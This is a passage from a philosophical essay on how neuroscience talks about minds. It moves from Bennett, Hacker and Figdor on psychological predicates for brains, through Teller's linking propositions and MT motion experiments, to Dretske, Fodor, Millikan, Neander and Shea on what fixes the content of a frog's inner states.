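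Bennett and Hacker go too far in the other direction when they include the *binding problem* among the questions that could have no answer. The problem is how the brain combines the colour, shape and movement of a thing when different groups of cells respond to each. We can ask this without making the mistake Kenny described, of imagining that the brain assembles a picture for itself to look at. We can ask how the woman is able to tell that the red thing and the moving thing are one bus, if different cells respond to redness and to movement. That is a question about what enables a person to do something, which is the kind of question Bennett and Hacker tell neuroscientists to ask.

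### Figdor's literalism

Carrie Figdor's *Pieces of Mind* (2018) interprets neuroscientists more literally than either Dennett or Bennett and Hacker do. In *1. The Problem*, a post introducing the book, Figdor observes that scientists now write in peer-reviewed journals that fruit flies and plants make decisions and that neurons have preferences. Her *literalism* holds that these verbs refer to the same capacities as when we apply them to people. The sentences could still be false, and in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)* Figdor allows that the science could be bad and that humans could turn out to be the only things with psychological properties. She insists only that evidence can settle the matter, which it could not do if the sentences were meaningless.

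Her comparison is with chemistry. The periodic table gave chemists a standard for sorting substances that did not depend on how they looked or tasted. Figdor thinks mathematical models are starting to do the same for psychology. One of them is the *drift-diffusion model* of a choice between two options, which Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978. In a simple version, a quantity *x* stands for the balance of evidence. It starts between two thresholds, one for each option, and changes from moment to moment by

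*dx* = *v dt* + *s dW*

Here *v* is the average rate at which the evidence comes to favour one option, *dW* is random noise, and *s* sets the size of that noise. The chooser picks the option whose threshold *x* reaches first, so the model predicts both how long a choice takes and how often each option is chosen. Fruit flies' behaviour also fits the model, and Figdor sees no good reason to say that people really decide and flies do not.

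In *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, Figdor extends the argument to parts. She denies that parts must have simpler capacities than the whole they help to explain. For example, a piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published a model of learning from reward in 1981 and suggested that it might apply to groups of neurons as well as to people and dogs. Twenty years later, Roland Suri and Wolfram Schultz used such a model to simulate patterns of neural activity.

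Whether this kind of repetition explains anything depends on the question being asked. Suppose a bus company decides to withdraw the number 12 because its board decides to. The word "decides" is literal both times, and the board's decision explains the company's, but it doesn't explain what deciding is. Drawing on Sober, Figdor similarly distinguishes explaining particular instances of an activity from explaining what unites them as a type. If neurons literally decide, that might help to explain why the woman got on this bus, but not how anything decides. The regress of homunculi is therefore a problem for theories of what seeing or deciding is, but it doesn't rule out every explanation that applies the same verb to a whole and its parts.

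Literalism faces a difficulty because very different kinds of things can fit the same equation. A pollen grain that drifts and jiggles in slowly moving water until it touches one of two glass walls would fit the equation for *x* well enough, but it doesn't decide anything. The model is a model of deciding because *x* stands for evidence about something, and the equation does not specify what it takes for a state of a fly or a neuron to stand for evidence.

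Figdor's case against Dennett is stronger. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor asks why the human version of a capacity should be the standard and every other version a diluted one. The mantis shrimp's vision is very different from ours, but that doesn't make it inferior. This is a good reason not to say that shrimps only "sort of" see. The shrimp example is less persuasive about neurons, because a shrimp uses its eyes to find food and avoid danger, and so passes Bennett and Hacker's test as well as Figdor's.

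### What one half of the brain knows

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Psychologists can then show a patient a picture on his left so that only his right hemisphere receives signals from it. He may say he saw nothing, yet pick out a matching object with his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls. If someone asks why he chose it, he may confidently give a reason that has nothing to do with the picture.

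One explanation of these results is that the left hemisphere does not know what the right hemisphere saw, and so comes up with its own interpretation of what the left hand is doing. Bennett and Hacker, who cite a paper by George Wolford, Michael Miller and Michael Gazzaniga (2000) for this explanation, object that it only redescribes the patient's behaviour in misleading terms. In their view, the patient behaves this way, as far as anyone can explain it, because the surgeon cut the corpus callosum and the two hemispheres have different functions.

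We can test this by rewriting the first half of the claim without "know" and "saw". Signals from the picture reached the right hemisphere and helped direct the left hand, but they could not reach the areas of the left hemisphere that the patient uses to speak. This version leads us to expect the same results, for example that he can point to the object with his left hand but not name it. Bennett and Hacker are therefore right that the explanation doesn't need the psychological words. However, a reader who had only the original sentence would also know what to expect, and it is hard to see how she could if the sentence were nonsense. It must have had some sense, even if "know" and "saw" did not have their ordinary one.

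The case is also awkward for the test of behaviour. The patient's hand movements suggest that he saw the picture, but his words suggest that he didn't. Bennett and Hacker could treat him like the child, as someone who meets some of the criteria for seeing and fails others, which seems right. But his right hemisphere controls the behaviour that counts in favour of his seeing, with little help from the left, and this is about as close as part of a brain could come to having behaviour of its own.

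Dennett can say that the right hemisphere sort of saw the picture. To make this informative, he has to add that it could guide a hand to a matching object but could not supply a name, which gives us the rewritten version again. On Figdor's view, the claim that the hemisphere saw the picture is literally true or literally false. But neither the drift-diffusion model nor the model of learning from reward specifies what it takes to see what is in a picture, so we would need another model to determine which it is.

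What neuroscientists mean when they say that a brain sees or believes is partly an empirical question. Bennett and Hacker have some evidence that they at least sometimes intend the ordinary sense. The physiologist J. Z. Young wrote that brains contain knowledge and information just as books and computers do, and books contain them in the ordinary sense. *The Nonsense View*, the chapter of Figdor's book about Bennett and Hacker's argument, reports that neuroscientists who know of the criticism do not endorse it. This suggests that they don't think they are talking nonsense, but it doesn't show that they are speaking literally, since someone who used "sees" as a metaphor would reject the criticism too.

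Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen published a 2009 paper titled "Representation of confidence associated with a decision by neurons in the parietal cortex". In a review of *Pieces of Mind*, Smortchkova expects most readers to resist taking this title literally. The title is ambiguous, because the neurons may be making the decision or only representing the confidence. We could find out how people understand such sentences by asking neuroscientists and lay readers what other claims about the neurons they would accept. Someone who agrees that the neurons decided, but thinks it absurd to ask whether the neurons had a good reason, is probably not using "decided" the way people use it about a friend.

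## How do vision scientists connect nerve cells with what is seen?

Vision scientists can leave open whether neurons literally decide anything, but they need a way to infer what someone saw from what her neurons did, or the reverse. In 1960 the physiologist Giles Brindley pointed out that physiological terms such as "firing rate" and perceptual terms such as "looks yellow" come from different realms of discourse. He argued that anyone who uses both in one hypothesis must state an assumption that joins them. Suppose a physiologist finds that two lights have exactly the same effect on a woman's retinas, and predicts that she won't be able to tell them apart. The prediction needs a further assumption, however obvious, because it is about the woman and the recordings are only about her cells.

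Brindley called these assumptions psychophysical linking hypotheses. He found only one general hypothesis that seemed rigorous enough to accept, which was that if two stimuli cause the sense organs to send physically indistinguishable signals to the brain, the resulting sensations must also be indistinguishable. He thought even this might be a truism. He also accepted some very specific hypotheses. For example, he thought it well established that the retinal tree, a branching pattern people can sometimes see, is the shadow of blood vessels in the eye.

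The vision scientist Davida Teller was more permissive. In "Linking Propositions" (1984), which Noe and Thompson reprint, she proposed that researchers should study the assumptions they actually use before condemning them for lack of rigour. The most testable ones have the form:

- People perceive X whenever the set of neurons Y is in one of the states Z.

To test such a proposition, a researcher would collect the widest possible range of stimuli that make people perceive X, and an equally varied range that do not, then check whether the neurons are in one of those states when people perceive X and not otherwise.

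### Two lights that look the same

Colour matching is the clearest example of a successful link. An experimenter lights one half of a small disc with pure yellow light and the other half with a mixture of red and green. A viewer can adjust the intensities until the two halves look exactly alike. The lights still differ physically, since a prism would split the mixture into red and green but would not split the yellow.

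The match depends on the cones, the photoreceptors we use in daylight. Most people have three kinds, which are most sensitive to long, middle and short wavelengths. A cone's response depends on how many photons it absorbs, not on their wavelengths. The table gives invented figures for how many photons the long-wave and middle-wave cones absorb from each light. It leaves out the short-wave cones because they absorb almost none of either light.

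| Light | Long-wave cones | Middle-wave cones |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of yellow | 13 | 8 |
| One unit of green | 5 | 6 |
| One unit of red | 4 | 1 |

If the viewer mixes one unit of green with two of red, the long-wave cones absorb 5 + 8 = 13 photons and the middle-wave cones absorb 6 + 2 = 8. These are the same numbers as for the yellow light, so the cones respond in the same way to both halves of the disc. The rest of the visual system receives only the cones' responses, so it cannot tell the two halves apart.

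Teller and Edward Pugh put this kind of reasoning in a general form in 1983. In a passage quoted by Movshon (2013), in *Three comments on Teller's "bridge locus"*, they treat vision as a series of maps, each of which takes the state of the system at one stage to its state at the next:

S → Φ⁽⁰⁾ → Φ⁽¹⁾ → … → Φ⁽ⁿ⁾ → Ψ

Here S is the set of external stimuli, Φ⁽⁰⁾ is the set of possible patterns of photon absorption, and Φ⁽¹⁾ to Φ⁽ⁿ⁾ are the possible states of neurons at later stages. Ψ is the set of conscious visual perceptions. Teller and Pugh called the neurons at the last stage before Ψ the *bridge locus*. A particular perception requires a particular pattern of activity there, but not activity elsewhere in the visual system. Stimulating the bridge locus in the right way without using the retina would presumably produce the same perception.

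Unlike the others, the last map, which they called M\*, goes from a neural state to a perceptual one. Physiologists can hope to measure both ends of every map between neural states, but they need a linking proposition to say anything about M\*.

A map gives only one output for each input. So if the yellow light and the mixture have the same effect on the cones, they must have the same effect at every later stage, including the last. Teller called this the *identity* proposition, meaning that identical physiological states lead to identical sensations. It closely resembles the principle of supervenience that Davidson appealed to.

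The identity proposition is equivalent to its contrapositive, which is that if someone can tell two lights apart, the lights must have different physiological effects. This lets scientists use what people see to refute physiological theories. For example, if we had only one kind of cone, only the number of photons absorbed would matter, so a viewer could make any red light match any green one by adjusting the intensity of one of them. People with normal colour vision can't do this in daylight, so they must have more than one kind of cone.

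The converse is that if two stimuli look the same, they have the same physiological effects. This is false as it stands, because different physiological effects can lead to the same sensation. For example, a dim lamp may look the same on or off to a woman who has just come in from bright sunshine. Her photoreceptors absorb more photons when the lamp is on, but the difference disappears at some later stage. Teller therefore proposed a weaker version, that if two stimuli look the same, their effects must become indistinguishable at or before the bridge locus. Even this may be false, since the bridge locus might have more possible states than there are sensations. But she knew of no case in which careful use of it had misled scientists. They had used it to infer from colour matches that the eye has only a few kinds of receptor.

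Horace Barlow and others objected that because neurons are noisy, no two neural states may ever be exactly the same, in which case the identity proposition would never apply. Teller's solution was to compare stimuli over many trials. If the physiological effects of two stimuli are statistically the same, people will do no better than chance at telling them apart. This also helps with ambiguous drawings such as the Necker cube, a wire-frame cube that seems to flip between two orientations although the signals from the eye hardly change. The statistical version requires only that two copies of the drawing appear in each orientation equally often, not that they look the same at every moment.

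The identity proposition is about as secure as a link between the two vocabularies could be, but we can't infer from it what the viewer sees. If we knew only that the cones responded identically to the two halves of the disc, we could predict that the halves would match, but not whether they would look yellow, blue or some other color.

### Teller's other families

Teller sorted general linking propositions into five families. Identity is the most secure, and the other four make bolder claims about how things look.

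The *similarity* family holds that similar neural states lead to similar sensations. Researchers more often rely on the converse, that similar sensations come from similar neural states. For example, light from both ends of the visible spectrum looks reddish, so they expect neurons to code the two in partly similar ways. They make the same assumption about Benham's top, a black and white disc that looks coloured when it spins. If they did not expect the disc to affect neurons in a similar way to coloured light, it is hard to see how they would recognise an explanation of its colours.

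Propositions about *mutual exclusivity* concern sensations that do not occur together. Nothing ordinarily looks both red and green at the same place, and scientists have inferred that some neural channel can signal either colour but not both at once. In 1983 Hewitt Crane and Thomas Piantanida reported that some people saw a reddish green under very unnatural conditions. Teller suggested that the two signals might exclude each other at an early stage of vision but not at the bridge locus. That is possible, but if we can always choose a different stage, it is hard to say what would refute the proposition.

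*Simplicity* propositions link simple sensations to simple neural states. For example, one particular yellow looks pure, while orange looks like a blend of red and yellow. According to the usual theory, the red-green channel is at its neutral point when we see that yellow. Teller thought these propositions appealing but weak, because scientists do not agree about what counts as simple.

The last family is *analogy*, in which scientists infer that a neural phenomenon explains a perceptual one because their graphs have the same shape. Such inferences sometimes work very well. After a long time in the dark, people are most sensitive to the wavelengths that rhodopsin, the pigment in the rods of the eye, absorbs best. The explanation of Mach bands is less convincing. Where a dark area shades gradually into a light one, people see a thin dark band at one end of the gradient and a thin bright band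 at the other. Textbooks explained the bands by noting that the firing rates of certain retinal cells dip and peak in about the same places.

Teller complained that this explanation does not cover why the rest of the visual system leaves the pattern unchanged. Without that step, the explanation works as if a homunculus were looking at the retina through a telescope. She also asked whether the same cells could account for how bright other things look, such as isolated spots of light.

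She had similar doubts about calling cells in the visual cortex "line detectors" because they fire fastest when a line has a particular orientation. Nobody calls a cone that is most sensitive to a wavelength of 570 nanometres a 570-nanometre detector, since a brighter light of another wavelength would have the same effect on it. Peter Lennie and Anthony Movshon found the same ambiguity in the visual cortex of cats, where striped patterns that differed in orientation, contrast and stripe width could produce identical responses in a single cell. We therefore can't work out what an animal is looking at from one cell's firing rate.

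### Monkeys and moving dots

The best-known attempt to link particular neurons with perception concerns the middle temporal area, or MT, a region of the visual cortex. Most MT neurons respond strongly to motion in one direction, the neuron's preferred direction, and weakly to motion in the opposite direction. Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992), in *The Analysis of Visual Motion*, recorded from 216 of these neurons in three rhesus monkeys and compared how well the neurons' responses and the monkeys' judgments distinguished opposite directions.

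The monkeys watched a display in which some of the dots moved together while the rest appeared at random. When no dots moved together, the display looked like the snow on an untuned television, and when all of them did, the whole pattern drifted one way. The researchers adjusted the position, size and speed of the display to suit the neuron they were recording, and the dots that moved together went in either the neuron's preferred direction or the opposite one. After two seconds, the monkey looked at one of two small lights to report the direction, and received water or juice if it was right. Each monkey needed four to six months of training.

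The proportion of correct answers, *P*, increased with the percentage of dots that moved together, *c*. The researchers described the increase with the formula:

*P* = 1 − 0.5 exp[−(*c*/*α*)^*β*]

If *c* is zero, *P* is 0.5, because the monkey can only guess. The threshold, *α*, is the percentage of dots at which the monkey is right about 82 per cent of the time, and *β* reflects how steeply the curve rises.

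The researchers needed a rule for turning a neuron's impulses into choices. At each value of *c*, they calculated how often the neuron would fire more on a randomly chosen trial with motion in its preferred direction than on one with motion in the opposite direction. The result is 50%, the same as guessing, if direction doesn't affect the neuron's firing, and 100% if the neuron always fires more for its preferred direction. The same formula then gives a threshold for the neuron.

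Most of the neurons were about as sensitive as the monkey. In one experiment the neuron's threshold was 4.4 per cent and the monkey's was 6.1 per cent. The gap was larger in some other experiments. One neuron had a threshold of 14.8 per cent when the monkey's was 3.7 per cent, and another had a threshold of 4.7 per cent when the monkey's was 13.0 per cent.

This is surprising because a monkey has many such neurons. If their random fluctuations were independent, averaging the responses of a hundred equally good neurons would reduce the noise by a factor of ten, and the monkey should do far better than any one of them. Britten and colleagues suggested that the monkey's choice may depend on only a few independent neurons, or on a larger number whose fluctuations are partly correlated, so that averaging removes less of the noise.

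The comparison is an analogy in Teller's sense, since it rests on the resemblance between two curves. It is much better than the Mach band analogy, because both curves came from the same animal watching the same display on the same trials. But it doesn't establish that the monkey's choices depended on those neurons, because the neurons' activity could be an excellent guide to the choices without having any effect on them.

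Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) had already tested for such an effect in *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*. Neighbouring neurons in MT tend to prefer the same direction of motion, so a weak electric current can stimulate a group that shares a preferred direction. When the researchers did this, the monkeys reported motion in that direction more often. *Microstimulation in visual area MT* (Salzman, Murasugi and colleagues, 1992), a fuller report, describes 139 experiments in which the researchers applied the current on a random half of the trials. The current had a statistically significant effect in 89 experiments, and in 86 of those it made the monkeys choose the preferred direction more often.

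The current might have made the monkeys favour one answer without changing how the dots looked to them. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) found that stimulating MT made choices of the preferred direction faster and choices of the opposite direction slower. We would expect this if the current acted like extra evidence of motion, but a monkey that simply leaned towards one answer might behave the same way. In later experiments, monkeys could sometimes decline to choose and take a smaller but certain reward. Stimulation affected how often they declined much as a change in the dots' motion would have, as if it had also changed their confidence. A mere preference for one of the lights would not obviously have this effect.

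*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) brought together evidence that damage to the visual area MT impairs judgements of motion, that MT neurons are sensitive enough to account for those judgements, and that stimulating MT changes them. At that point it would have been reasonable to propose that a monkey, or a person, perceives upward motion whenever the MT neurons tuned to upward motion are firing more than those tuned to downward motion.

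### A display that separates MT from what people see

In *Dissociation of Neuronal and Psychophysical Responses to Local and Global Motion*, Hedges, Gartshteyn and colleagues (2011) devised a display that poses a problem for this proposal. Small patches appear briefly, one after another, in a row. Each contains a pattern that drifts left or right, which is the local motion. The order in which the patches appear gives the row as a whole a direction, which is the global motion. The two motions can be in opposite directions, as when a wave travels left round a stadium while each spectator waves an arm to the right.

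The researchers recorded from 85 neurons in MT, 47 in anaesthetised macaques and 38 in awake ones. They scored each neuron on an index that is about 1 if it responds to only one of two opposite directions and about 0 if direction makes no difference. The average was about 0.9 for local motion (the drift within the patches) and within 0.05 of zero for global motion (the movement of the row).

People who look straight at the display mostly see the global motion. When seven observers tried to judge the local motion of the middle patch, the global motion made them less accurate and often led them to report that the patch was drifting in the global direction. Predicting what people see from the most active MT neurons would therefore give the wrong answer when the two directions conflict.

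The neurons belonged to macaques and the reports came from people, but Hedges and colleagues offer two explanations that do not depend on this difference between species. Neurons in some other area may respond to global motion and compete with those in MT to determine what we see. Or perception may depend on activity in MT and other early areas in a more complicated way than a simple count of which neurons fire most. On the second explanation, MT could still be part of the neural basis of seeing global motion. The display would then refute a particular linking proposition about MT, but not the claim that some such proposition is true.

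### Is there a bridge locus?

Movshon took part in both the 1992 and 2011 studies. He thinks MT is probably the strongest candidate in the cortex for the bridge locus of any kind of visual perception, but he doubts that the idea of a bridge locus is still useful.

One of his reasons is anatomical. The chain of maps suggests that information passes through the visual system in a fixed order. In 1991 anatomists knew of fewer than a third of the possible connections between the visual areas of the cortex, but later work found at least two thirds of them. Information can take many routes through this network, including routes back to earlier areas, and the areas have no unique order. We therefore have little reason to expect a single stage that comes after all the others and immediately before perception.

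Another reason is that what we see seems to depend on prior expectations as well as on the signals from the eye. The same image could come from many different scenes. Bayes's theorem tells us how to weigh them up:

P(scene | image) ∝ P(image | scene) × P(scene)

The last term is the prior probability of the scene, which is its probability before the image is taken into account. Researchers can explain several motion illusions by supposing that perception gives slow movement a high prior probability. Some think a separate group of neurons encodes such priors. Others think priors are implicit in how many neurons respond most strongly to each kind of stimulus, and both could be true. If perception works like this, the relevant neurons may well be scattered across the brain, and random variation in their activity may be part of how they represent uncertainty. Teller and Pugh's maps were deterministic,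 so random variation had no such role in them.

Movshon also discusses the philosopher Ned Block's proposal that activity in MT produces an experience of motion only when signals return to MT from elsewhere. If Block is right, the same neurons could belong to the bridge locus at one moment and not at the next. Norcia (2013), in *Linking perception to neural activity as measured by visual evoked potentials*, suggests that the bridge locus could change over time and from one cortical area to another. That fits the anatomy better, but it means abandoning the idea that the bridge locus is a place.

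Movshon concludes that the concept, though not false, has become too complex and amorphous to guide research. His criticisms are less serious for linking propositions in general, because Teller's general form doesn't require the neurons to be close together. But that form becomes harder to use as the set of neurons grows. If the set includes most of the brain, researchers can't record from all of it, and it may never be in the same state twice.

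None of these criticisms undermines the cone explanation of colour matching. That explanation does not depend on the order of later stages, and the viewer sees both halves of the disc at the same time. If her cones respond identically to both halves, her expectations and signals between areas of her cortex can't easily affect one half more than the other.

### What the experiments connect

The experiments on MT establish an empirical mapping under conditions that include a trained monkey, a noisy display and a choice between two opposite directions. They also provide evidence that the neurons help to cause the choices. They don't establish a bridge law for seeing motion, since the proposed rule fails for one unusual display. The results are compatible with Davidson's denial of strict laws, which in any case concerned beliefs. The identity proposition is much closer to a law, but it only links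 sameness in the neurons with sameness in what the viewer can report.

Experimenters who make these connections deliberately collect only limited evidence of what the subject sees. Parker and Newsome (1998) observe that a doctor may begin by asking a patient to describe what he sees, but will normally set him a definite task once there is a hypothesis to test. Britten's monkeys could respond only by looking at one of two lights. We naturally describe a monkey that looks at the upper light as reporting that the dots moved up, and this is probably right. But the monkey had no way to report that the movement looked faint or jerky, or that it hadn't really seen any.

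"Perceives" in Teller's general form is also not a success verb, so it doesn't imply that what is perceived is really there. When an electric current makes a monkey report upward motion, there may be no upward motion on the screen. If the current affects perception at all, the monkey at most seems to see the dots moving up. The experiments therefore link neurons with how things look, and we need facts about the display as well to link neurons with seeing.

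Much more is missing in the case of the woman at the bus stop, who sees that the number 12 is late. Whether it is late depends on the timetable as well as on what is in front of her. If the company had changed the timetable overnight without telling anyone, her brain could be in the same state, but she would only think the bus was late. Similarly, if she were looking at the life-size advertisement, she would only seem to see a bus.

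## Can causes and functions fix what an inner state is about?

An experimenter who links a group of neurons with upward motion already knows what upward motion is. The link doesn't explain why anything in a brain is about motion, or about a bus. Since the late 1970s, several philosophers have tried to explain this by *naturalising* content. They look for conditions under which an inner state represents one thing rather than another. The conditions can use words such as "cause", "law", "probability" and "function", but not "means", "represents" or "believes".

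The conditions that fix what an inner state is about need not match anything people have in mind when they discuss one another's thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* compares finding these conditions to discovering what water is. People could recognise water long before anyone knew its composition, and they may likewise be able to recognise beliefs without knowing what makes a belief about one thing rather than another.

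### The frog and the pellet

A favourite example in this debate is a frog catching flies. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres in frogs' optic nerves while moving objects in front of the eye. They found four main types of fibre. One type, which they called convexity detectors, responded to a small dark object moving through a particular part of the scene. The object had to be about three degrees across or less (a thumb at arm's length is about two). These fibres didn't respond to a long straight edge or to a change in the general lighting. They also stayed quiet when the researchers waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the frog. They responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but stopped responding when the object and the photograph moved together.

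Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". They also noted that a frog will leap at any insect-sized object that moves like an insect, and will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move.

Suppose someone flicks a lead pellet past a frog. The cells fire, and the frog shoots out its tongue and swallows the pellet. Whether the firing misrepresented the pellet depends on what the firing means:

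| If the firing means | A passing fly | A passing beetle, good to eat | A passing pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fly" | correct | mistaken | mistaken |
| "food" | correct | correct | mistaken |
| "small dark moving thing" | correct | correct | correct |

Two physiologists could agree about the light, the cells and the tongue and still disagree about which row is right, and a theory of content should resolve that disagreement.

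### Dretske on information

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske tried to build content out of information, which he thought existed in the world long before there were minds. The ring of a telephone carries the information that someone has dialled its number, and tracks in snow carry information about animals, whether or not anyone notices. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives this definition. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if:

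P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1

Here *k* is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. Together with *k*, the signal must make it certain that *s* is *F*, and *k* alone must not. Knowledge is an intentional notion, but Dretske thought one could eliminate *k* by applying the definition again to whatever the receiver knows. We can ignore *k* for a frog's retina.

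Dretske had three reasons for insisting on a probability of 1. Suppose 0.9 were enough. The firing might make it 0.91 probable that the thing is a fly and 0.91 probable that it is within reach. If these were independent, the probability of a fly within reach would be only about 0.83, so the firing would carry each piece of information but not the two together. The same arithmetic would prevent information from passing along a chain of signals, even if no single link lost it. And any lower threshold would be arbitrary. If someone draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, we can't know that it is red just from knowing what was in the bag.

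Suppes, in *Probability and information*, objected that a probability of 1 is too much to require. Dretske answered worries of this kind by saying that we always calculate such probabilities against background conditions that we treat as fixed. A driver can learn from a fuel gauge how much petrol is left, even though the gauge's spring could in principle break.

Information in this sense already has one of the features that Chisholm used to identify the intentional. If every sphere in a room just happens to be plastic, a signal can carry the information that something is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic. Dretske readily admitted that even a thermometer has this much intentionality.

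But this account does not allow for error. If the firing carries the information that a fly is present, the probability of a fly given the firing is 1, so there is a fly. Now suppose that pellets cause one firing in two hundred, and flies cause the rest. Given the firing, the probability of a fly is 0.995, so the firing never carries the information that a fly is present, even when one is. It carries only the information that there is a fly or a pellet, which is true when a pellet goes past. Anything else that sets off the cells is added to the list of alternatives, so what should be a mistake about a fly becomes a truth about a fly or something else. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. We could treat the absence of pellets as one of the fixed conditions, but then, when a pellet arrived, the firing would carry no information about flies, rather than false information.

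Dretske's solution was to look at how a state came to have its role. Blue ink on a map means water even where the map-maker has put it by mistake, because the map-maker uses blue ink to carry information about water. Nobody assigns a role to a nerve cell, but learning may give it one. When a child is taught to pick out birds, some structure in her head develops to carry the information that something is a bird. If she sees an aeroplane and says "bird", that structure is active although no bird is there, and she has a false belief.

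One difficulty is that a child makes mistakes while learning. If the structure sometimes responds to aeroplanes during her lessons, it does not carry the information that something is a bird even then. Another is that frogs snap at flies without needing lessons. In 1986 Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, and immediately raised a problem for it. Some bacteria that cannot live in oxygen contain tiny magnets, which steer them towards magnetic north and so down into oxygen-free mud. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up into oxygen and die. The magnets seem to have misrepresented where the oxygen is. But we could just as well say that their function is to indicate the local magnetic field, in which case they made no error.

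### Fodor on which causes depend on which

Fodor tried to separate the causes that fix content from the causes of error without mentioning functions. A child may think "horse" when she sees a horse, and also when she sees a cow on a dark night. But cows on dark nights have this effect only because horses do. If horses did not make her think "horse", cows wouldn't either. Horses would still have this effect if she learned to recognise cows in the dark. Fodor called this relation *asymmetric dependence*. He proposed that when other things cause a thought only because one kind of thing does, and not the reverse, the thought is about that kind of thing. The child's thought "horse" is therefore about horses even when a cow causes it, and in that case she is mistaken.

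In the frog's case this test seems to favour "small dark moving thing". Flies and pellets both set off the cells because they are small, dark and moving, so the pellets' effect doesn't depend on the flies'. A frog that lost its sensitivity to such things would ignore both. On that reading, the frog that swallows the pellet has made no mistake.

But the dependence goes further than the pellet. Small dark moving things affect the cells only because they cast a certain pattern of light on the retina, and anything else that produced the same pattern would have the same effect. By the same test, the firing ought to be about patterns of light. Fodor could reply that people, at least, can detect a horse in indefinitely many ways, so there is no single pattern for their thoughts to be about, but this is less plausible for a frog's retina. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that his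 theory applies to an "intact" perceiver, presumably one whose eyes and brain work properly. If so, Fodor needs an account of what it is to work properly, which theories based on functions claim to provide.

### Functions without purposes

These theories usually define an organ's function as the effect for which natural selection favoured organs of that kind. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals with hearts left more offspring because of the pumping, so the function of a heart is to pump. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has that function, so we can say that it is failing. This can be true without anyone having intended anything, and it doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything about it. Proponents hope to explain false belief as a similar kind of failure.

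In Ruth Millikan's theory, first published in 1984, what a representation means depends on whatever uses it, which she calls its *consumer*. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped beavers survive when there was danger, so the splash means danger, even if most splashes are false alarms. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the same analysis to monkeys' alarm calls. In the frog, one consumer is the system that controls the tongue. Past systems of this kind helped preserve themselves by feeding frogs, which they did only when the tongue landed on something nutritious. Millikan concludes that the firing means "frog food". Firing in response to the pellet is then a mistake, and the mistake explains why the frog got nothing from its effort.

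To benefit, frogs also needed oxygen, gravity, a fly free of disease, and no crow standing nearby. So the firing might mean "uninfected food, with no crow about". Millikan can exclude oxygen and gravity because they are always there, whereas the content of a state should vary with the state. It is less clear that this excludes the conditions about infection or the crow.

Karen Neander's theory looks instead at how the system produces the state. She holds that a visual system can have the function of responding to something, that is, of going into a certain state because of it. Her conditions for a state *R* to represent *C*, and not some nearer cause *N* such as light on the retina, are roughly these:

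1. Natural selection favoured the system for producing *R* in response to *C*.
2. If it also favoured the system for producing *R* in response to *N*, this was because responding to *N* was a means of responding to *C*, and not the other way round.

The second condition deals with the problem that Fodor's test left open, since frogs respond to things in front of them by responding to patterns of light. The first condition excludes food, because a frog's eye reacts the same way to a nutritious object and a useless one of the same size, shade and motion, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. Neander therefore concludes that the firing means something like "small dark moving thing", so a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly. Error is still possible on this view, because a frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will snap at an experimenter's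 hand or its own limbs.

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows how Millikan's and Neander's theories differ. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a state that red things cause. They enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb a hill towards the red of the sunrise, which takes them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation only because it helps the kimu escape the snorf. Millikan accepts that on her theory the state means something like "fewer snorf this way", even though the kimu may never have seen a snorf and would willingly approach a crowd of them around a red flag. On Neander's theory it means "red", which seems a much better description of what the kimu see. But Millikan can ask how any animal could represent something as nutritious if a state can only be about what causes it, since nutritiousness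 is invisible.

### Shea's task functions

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, begins from what representations are supposed to explain. We explain why an animal's behaviour succeeded or failed by saying that it represented something correctly or misrepresented it. So a theory of content first needs an account of what counts as success.

Shea does this with *task functions*. An outcome is a task function when the system produces it robustly, from many starting positions and despite disturbances, and when some past process has stabilised the system's behaviour because it had that outcome. That process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the behaviour's contribution to keeping the animal alive. Content then depends on *exploitable relations* between inner states and the world, which the system uses to perform its task. One such relation is a correlation between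 a state and some condition outside. Another is a correspondence of structure, as when relations between cells in a rat's brain match relations between places in a maze.

A frog can catch flies from many positions, and getting fed helped to preserve the behaviour. If the frog's task is to get food into its stomach, the correlation between the firing and food within reach most directly explains its success. The correlation with small dark moving things helps only because such things are usually food. Shea's account therefore seems to support "food", as Millikan's does. But frogs are also robustly good at catching small dark moving things, and this also helped to preserve the behaviour. If we took that as the task, the account would support Neander's answer.

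### How much the theories leave undecided

Fodor came to think that functions could never settle what an inner state is about. If nearly all the small dark moving things in a pond are flies, snapping at small dark moving things is as useful to a frog as snapping at flies. He concluded that we may describe the function of the frog's cells either way. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. A heart's pumping and thumping always go together, but only the pumping made a difference to survival.

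That reply works for the heart but not for the frog, as Neander herself pointed out. The cells respond to small dark moving things, which helps the frog to catch them, and so to feed and leave offspring. Every step in this sequence contributed to selection, and none is a side effect like the heart's thumping. Each theory therefore needs a further rule for choosing a step. Millikan chooses the step at which the animal benefits, and Neander chooses the step that causes the state.

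Some philosophers have tried to combine the answers, suggesting for example that the firing means "small dark moving food". *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to solve the problem and reports a consensus that none is convincing. Frances Egan, commenting on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, also doubts that either informational or functional theories can pick out contents as determinate as the ones we normally ascribe.

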